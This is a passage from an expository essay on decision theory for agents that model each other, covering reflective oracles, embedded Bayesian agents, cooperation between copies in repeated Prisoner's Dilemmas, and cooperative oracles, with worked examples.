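To end this process, the players need a list that already contains the best responses to itself. Short lists like this are easy to find. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a list containing only "always defect" works, but an agent who uses it cannot learn anything. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines the problem as finding a reasonably large class of policies with this property. Listing every computable program does not solve it, because the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent, considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is not itself computable, so it is outside the class it considers, and two AIXI agents may never learn to predict each other.

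### Reflective oracles

A halting oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that use the oracle themselves. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe one that can. It works as follows:

1. A program may toss coins and may send queries to the oracle. A query names a program M, an input x and a fraction p.
2. The query asks whether M returns 1 on input x with probability greater than p. M may send queries to the same oracle, including queries about the program that is asking.
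3. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p.
4. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random only when, as here, the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query.

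Two programs can use the oracle to predict each other. Take the game of chicken from the last section, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and −10. If he swerves with probability q, going straight is better for her when

5q − 10(1 − q) > 3q + (1 − q), which simplifies to q > 11/13, or about 85%.

Suppose each driver's program queries the oracle on whether the other driver will swerve with probability greater than 11/13. The program goes straight if the answer is "yes" and swerves if it is "no". Three sets of answers are consistent.

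| Answer to her | Answer to him | Result | Payoffs (hers, his) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | She goes straight, he swerves | 5, 1 |
| No | Yes | She swerves, he goes straight | 1, 5 |
| Yes with probability 2/13 | Yes with probability 2/13 | Each swerves with probability 11/13 | About 2.7 each |

These are the three Nash equilibria of the game. The drivers cannot both be certain to go straight, because the oracle would then tell each of them that the other would go straight. In the third equilibrium, they still crash about 2.4% of the time.

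A reflective oracle has to answer every query about every such program consistently, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one does. Start with any assignment of answers, which may include random ones. It determines how all the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers would have been correct. A reflective oracle is an assignment that is correct given the behaviour it produces, or in other words a fixed point. Because the oracle may answer at random when a probability is exactly p, the set of correct answers has no gaps, and a fixed-point theorem of the kind John Nash used for his equilibria applies. (If a program might never finish, the oracle may treat the missing probability as belonging to either output.)

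An agent with such an oracle can follow CDT in a world that contains other agents like her. She doesn't need to be told who the other players are, because they are parts of the program that describes her environment. Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem with a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents the same result and notes that such an agent has a grain of truth even when her environment contains other Bayesian agents as powerful as she is.

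Agents that can learn to predict each other may still act badly. Leike and colleagues note that in an unknown environment, a Bayesian agent may choose badly forever because it never tries the actions that would correct its beliefs. They get a better result with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Such agents come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to defect, even if they are copies.

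### Predicting one's own actions

Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, want their agents to use the fact that other agents may resemble them. A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about her environment, and treats her own choices as coming from outside it. An *embedded Bayesian agent* has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes her. Each hypothesis therefore predicts her actions as well as her observations. At every step, she does the following:

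1. For each available action, she calculates the probabilities of what she will observe, conditional on her history and on taking that action. She looks ahead to later steps in the same way.
2. She takes the action with the highest expected reward.
3. She observes the result.
4. She revises the probability of every universe, using both the result and her own action.

If a second agent cooperates in most of the universes where the first does, the first agent's own cooperation raises her probability that the second will cooperate. Reasoning this way is EDT applied to a series of decisions. Meulemans and colleagues prefer EDT to CDT because it allows more cooperation and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions on a causal graph. They do not consider FDT, because they find it hard to formalise in this setting and not closely related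 to current AI models.

They define the *functional similarity* between an agent's policy π and her environment ν, which may contain other agents, as

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

where w(π, ν) is her prior probability for the two together, and w(π) and w(ν) are her prior probabilities for each separately. S is zero if learning one would tell her nothing about the other. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that she thinks two programs will both cooperate with probability 0.4, both defect with probability 0.4, and differ in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.1. Each program then has an even chance of cooperating. S is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits, when the moves match, and about −1.32 bits when they differ. The average is 0.28 bits. This average is the *mutual information* between her policy and her environment, a standard measure of how much one tells her about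 the other.

The average would be the same if the other program usually did the opposite of what the agent did. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that S measures any connection between policy and environment, including connections unrelated to similarity. This does not mislead the agent, because she chooses using the conditional probabilities, not S. If S is zero for every universe, she behaves exactly like a standard Bayesian agent.

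### Copies that have to find out they are copies

Meulemans and colleagues apply their theory to two identical agents who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but do not know that they are identical. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other player having exactly the same policy as its own. With the remaining probability, the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same prior.

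With these payoffs, as in the earlier case of partly similar players, she should cooperate once she thinks there is a more than 50% chance that the other player is a copy and so will make the same move. Her evidence is that their moves keep matching. Suppose a randomly drawn policy has a 5% chance of always defecting against a defector, and is otherwise as likely to cooperate as to defect in each new round. If α is 10%, the game goes as follows.

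| Round | Probability that the other player is a copy | What both do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 2 | 17% | Defect |
| 3 | 28% | Defect |
| 4 | 40% | Defect |
| 5 | 50.4% | Cooperate |
| 6 | 79% | Cooperate |

The two agents continue to cooperate. If their moves ever differed, each would know that the other was not a copy, and both would defect in every later round.

In general, the agents begin to cooperate in the first round for which α > m/(1 + m), where m is the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. In this example m never falls below 5%, so the agents cooperate only if α is above about 4.8%. If α is 4%, the probability that the other player is a copy rises towards 45% and stops there, because an independent player who always defects would have behaved in the same way. Both agents then defect forever, although they are as similar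 as before. An FDT agent that knew from the start that it faced a copy would cooperate in the first round.

### Subjective and common standards

The outcome of each version of this game is a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, a set of policies and beliefs. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response given her beliefs, calculated by conditioning on her actions, and her beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens. In an approximate version, her beliefs need only be within a small distance ε of the correct probabilities.

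The main convergence theorem assumes that:

- The agents repeat the same game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs.
- Each agent's prior contains a grain of truth about the universe, including her own policy.
- She gives every finite history a positive probability, so that she can always condition on any action.
- She always chooses the best response given her beliefs.

For any ε, there is then a finite time after which the agents stay in an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. If the agents see different things, as they usually do outside such games, a similar theorem holds for a version of the equilibrium that allows for private information.

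An agent also needs beliefs about what would happen if she took an action she never takes. She can calculate this at any finite time, because every action still has some probability. But as she becomes certain of her own policy, the probability of every other action goes to zero, and in the limit the probabilities conditional on those actions are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define them as limits. For example, suppose an agent believes that both players will cooperate with probability 1 − e and both will defect with probability e. However small e is, she concludes that if she defected, the other player would too, so she cooperates.

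Now suppose she assigns probability e to the outcome where she defects and the other player cooperates. She then concludes that defecting would get her 3, so cooperating is no longer her best response. As e goes to zero, both sets of beliefs approach certainty that both players will cooperate. The two sets lead to opposite choices, but she couldn't learn which is right by observing two players who always cooperate.

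For this reason, Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which all the agents judge actions that nobody takes by the same *dependency distribution*, which gives a probability to each combination of the agents' policies. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only embedded equilibrium is mutual cooperation if the players' moves must match, and mutual defection if their moves are independent. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under a distribution that holds the other players' policies fixed. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but not every subjective equilibrium is an embedded one.

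The theory takes the dependency distribution as given, just as FDT takes its graph and Dai's algorithm takes its mathematical intuition, which play the same role. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that the distribution might reflect shared genes, or a designer's decision to train an agent against itself. They prove that agents who all start with the same beliefs will eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate embedded equilibrium, but the proof relies on a common prior, which Demski saw no good reason to assume for agents with separate origins.

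### A prior that favours simple universes

Agents might reach similar beliefs without a designer if they all favoured simple hypotheses. Under Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, a program whose shortest description is n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose describing one agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents of this complexity takes about 2,000 bits, but describing a universe with two copies of one agent takes only slightly more than 1,000, because the shared program has to be described only once. The universe with copies therefore has far more weight.

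Meulemans and colleagues prove that this prior always gives positive mutual information between an agent's policy and her environment. The result holds for any universal computer and encoding used to measure description length. They argue from this that embedded agents need no special assumption that others resemble them, and that α should be large in the game between copies.

The theorem does not determine how large α should be, and the mutual information could be positive but too small to change any decision. The prior does give more weight to a copy than to an opponent that runs her program and does the opposite. If the instruction to reverse the output takes 10 bits, the reversing opponent has about a thousandth of the copy's weight. This is an advantage over a measure of shared information, which would treat the two opponents almost alike. But the length of the instruction depends on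 the choice of universal computer.

Another example weakens the link between similarity and cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues describe a standard Bayesian agent who considers it possible that her environment copies her moves. She starts to cooperate under the same conditions as the embedded agent, but because she falsely believes that her move causes the other player's. They argue that a preference for simplicity favors the hypothesis that the other player is an identical agent over the hypothesis that the environment copies her. That is not obvious, because "the other player's move is the same as mine" is also a very short description.

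To use the universal prior, embedded agents need a class of universes that contains agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues provide two such classes, one of which extends the earlier work with reflective oracles. The other uses a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that averages over all programs of a certain kind, including programs that consult the predictor itself. They prove that such a predictor exists for any suitable prior. Agents who use it must share a prior and may consult it only a limited number of times before each action, which limits how far ahead they can plan. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, but their treatment of programs that never finish is arbitrary.

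No computer could use either class exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that approach each correct answer but cannot determine how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) says this makes a real-world role for them "at least distantly plausible".

### Actions nobody tries

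An embedded agent treats her next action as unknown and conditions on it. She never supposes that her program returns something it does not, so she does not need logical counterfactuals. But because she conditions on her action, she has the same difficulties as other followers of EDT, such as paying in XOR blackmail. She also updates on what she observes, so she refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

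An agent's beliefs about actions she has never tried can also keep her from discovering that those beliefs are wrong. When agents know their own payoffs, this can do only limited damage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always yields at least 1, so no belief about the other player could lead an agent to cooperate alone and get 0. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that if agents have to learn the rewards from experience, any deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium in any environment, given suitable beliefs. For example, two drivers could crash into each other every day because each believes that swerving would be even worse, and they would never discover the mistake because neither ever swerves.

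This is the same trap as in Garrabrant's 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent with a logical inductor never learned that the $10 bill was worth more. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that learning by Bayes' rule is not enough and that agents have to explore. They mention Thompson sampling, but leave for future work how to adapt it to agents whose beliefs about themselves and others are connected. This may be difficult, because independent exploration can destroy the correlation between copies and therefore the cooperation that the theory was meant to explain.

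### Choosing among oracles

The definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which of the three sets of answers the oracle gives in the game of chicken. In other games, some of the consistent answers are worse for everyone. Similarly, Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior allows only one reflective universal inductor.

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed choosing among the reflective oracles by giving each program a utility function, perhaps written as a comment in its code. A cooperative oracle is then roughly one whose results for the programs are Pareto efficient among those that reflective oracles can produce. Garrabrant worked on this with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

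For example, suppose that two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each uses the oracle to cooperate with exactly the same probability as the other. Any shared probability p is consistent. Each program then averages

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

which is 1 if they never cooperate, 2.25 if they do so half the time, and 3 if they always do. A cooperative oracle selects the last.

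This works only because the programs allow more than one value of p. Two programs that follow CDT defect regardless of the oracle's answers, so no other set of answers would improve the outcome. Pareto efficiency also does not select a single result in the game of chicken. The three possible results give the players 5 and 1, 1 and 5, or about 2.7 each, and moving from any of them to another makes someone worse off. The proposal can therefore rule out outcomes that are bad for everyone, but it does not help players divide the gains.

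*Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* explains that one theorem about cooperative oracles assumes each player's strategy is continuous, and that nobody has yet found a way to drop this assumption. The two drivers' programs violate it because they switch abruptly from swerving to going straight when the other driver's probability of swerving passes 11/13.

Another approach changes the programs instead of the oracle. *reflective oracles and superationality* describes a program that queries the oracle about how both players will act and checks whether some pair of moves would be better for both. If so, the program makes its part of that pair slightly more likely. The oracle must predict this change too, so its prediction can be consistent only if no such improvement exists. This is meant to rule out mutual defection.

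Garrabrant stopped his series of posts so that a coauthor could write the work up as a paper, and later said he did not intend to return to it.

All of these results assume that the players use the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* calls this assumption critical and hard to justify. If the two drivers had different oracles, each driver's oracle would describe how the other driver would act if they both used it. Her oracle could predict that he would swerve, while his predicted that she would. Each oracle would be consistent, but both drivers would go straight and crash.
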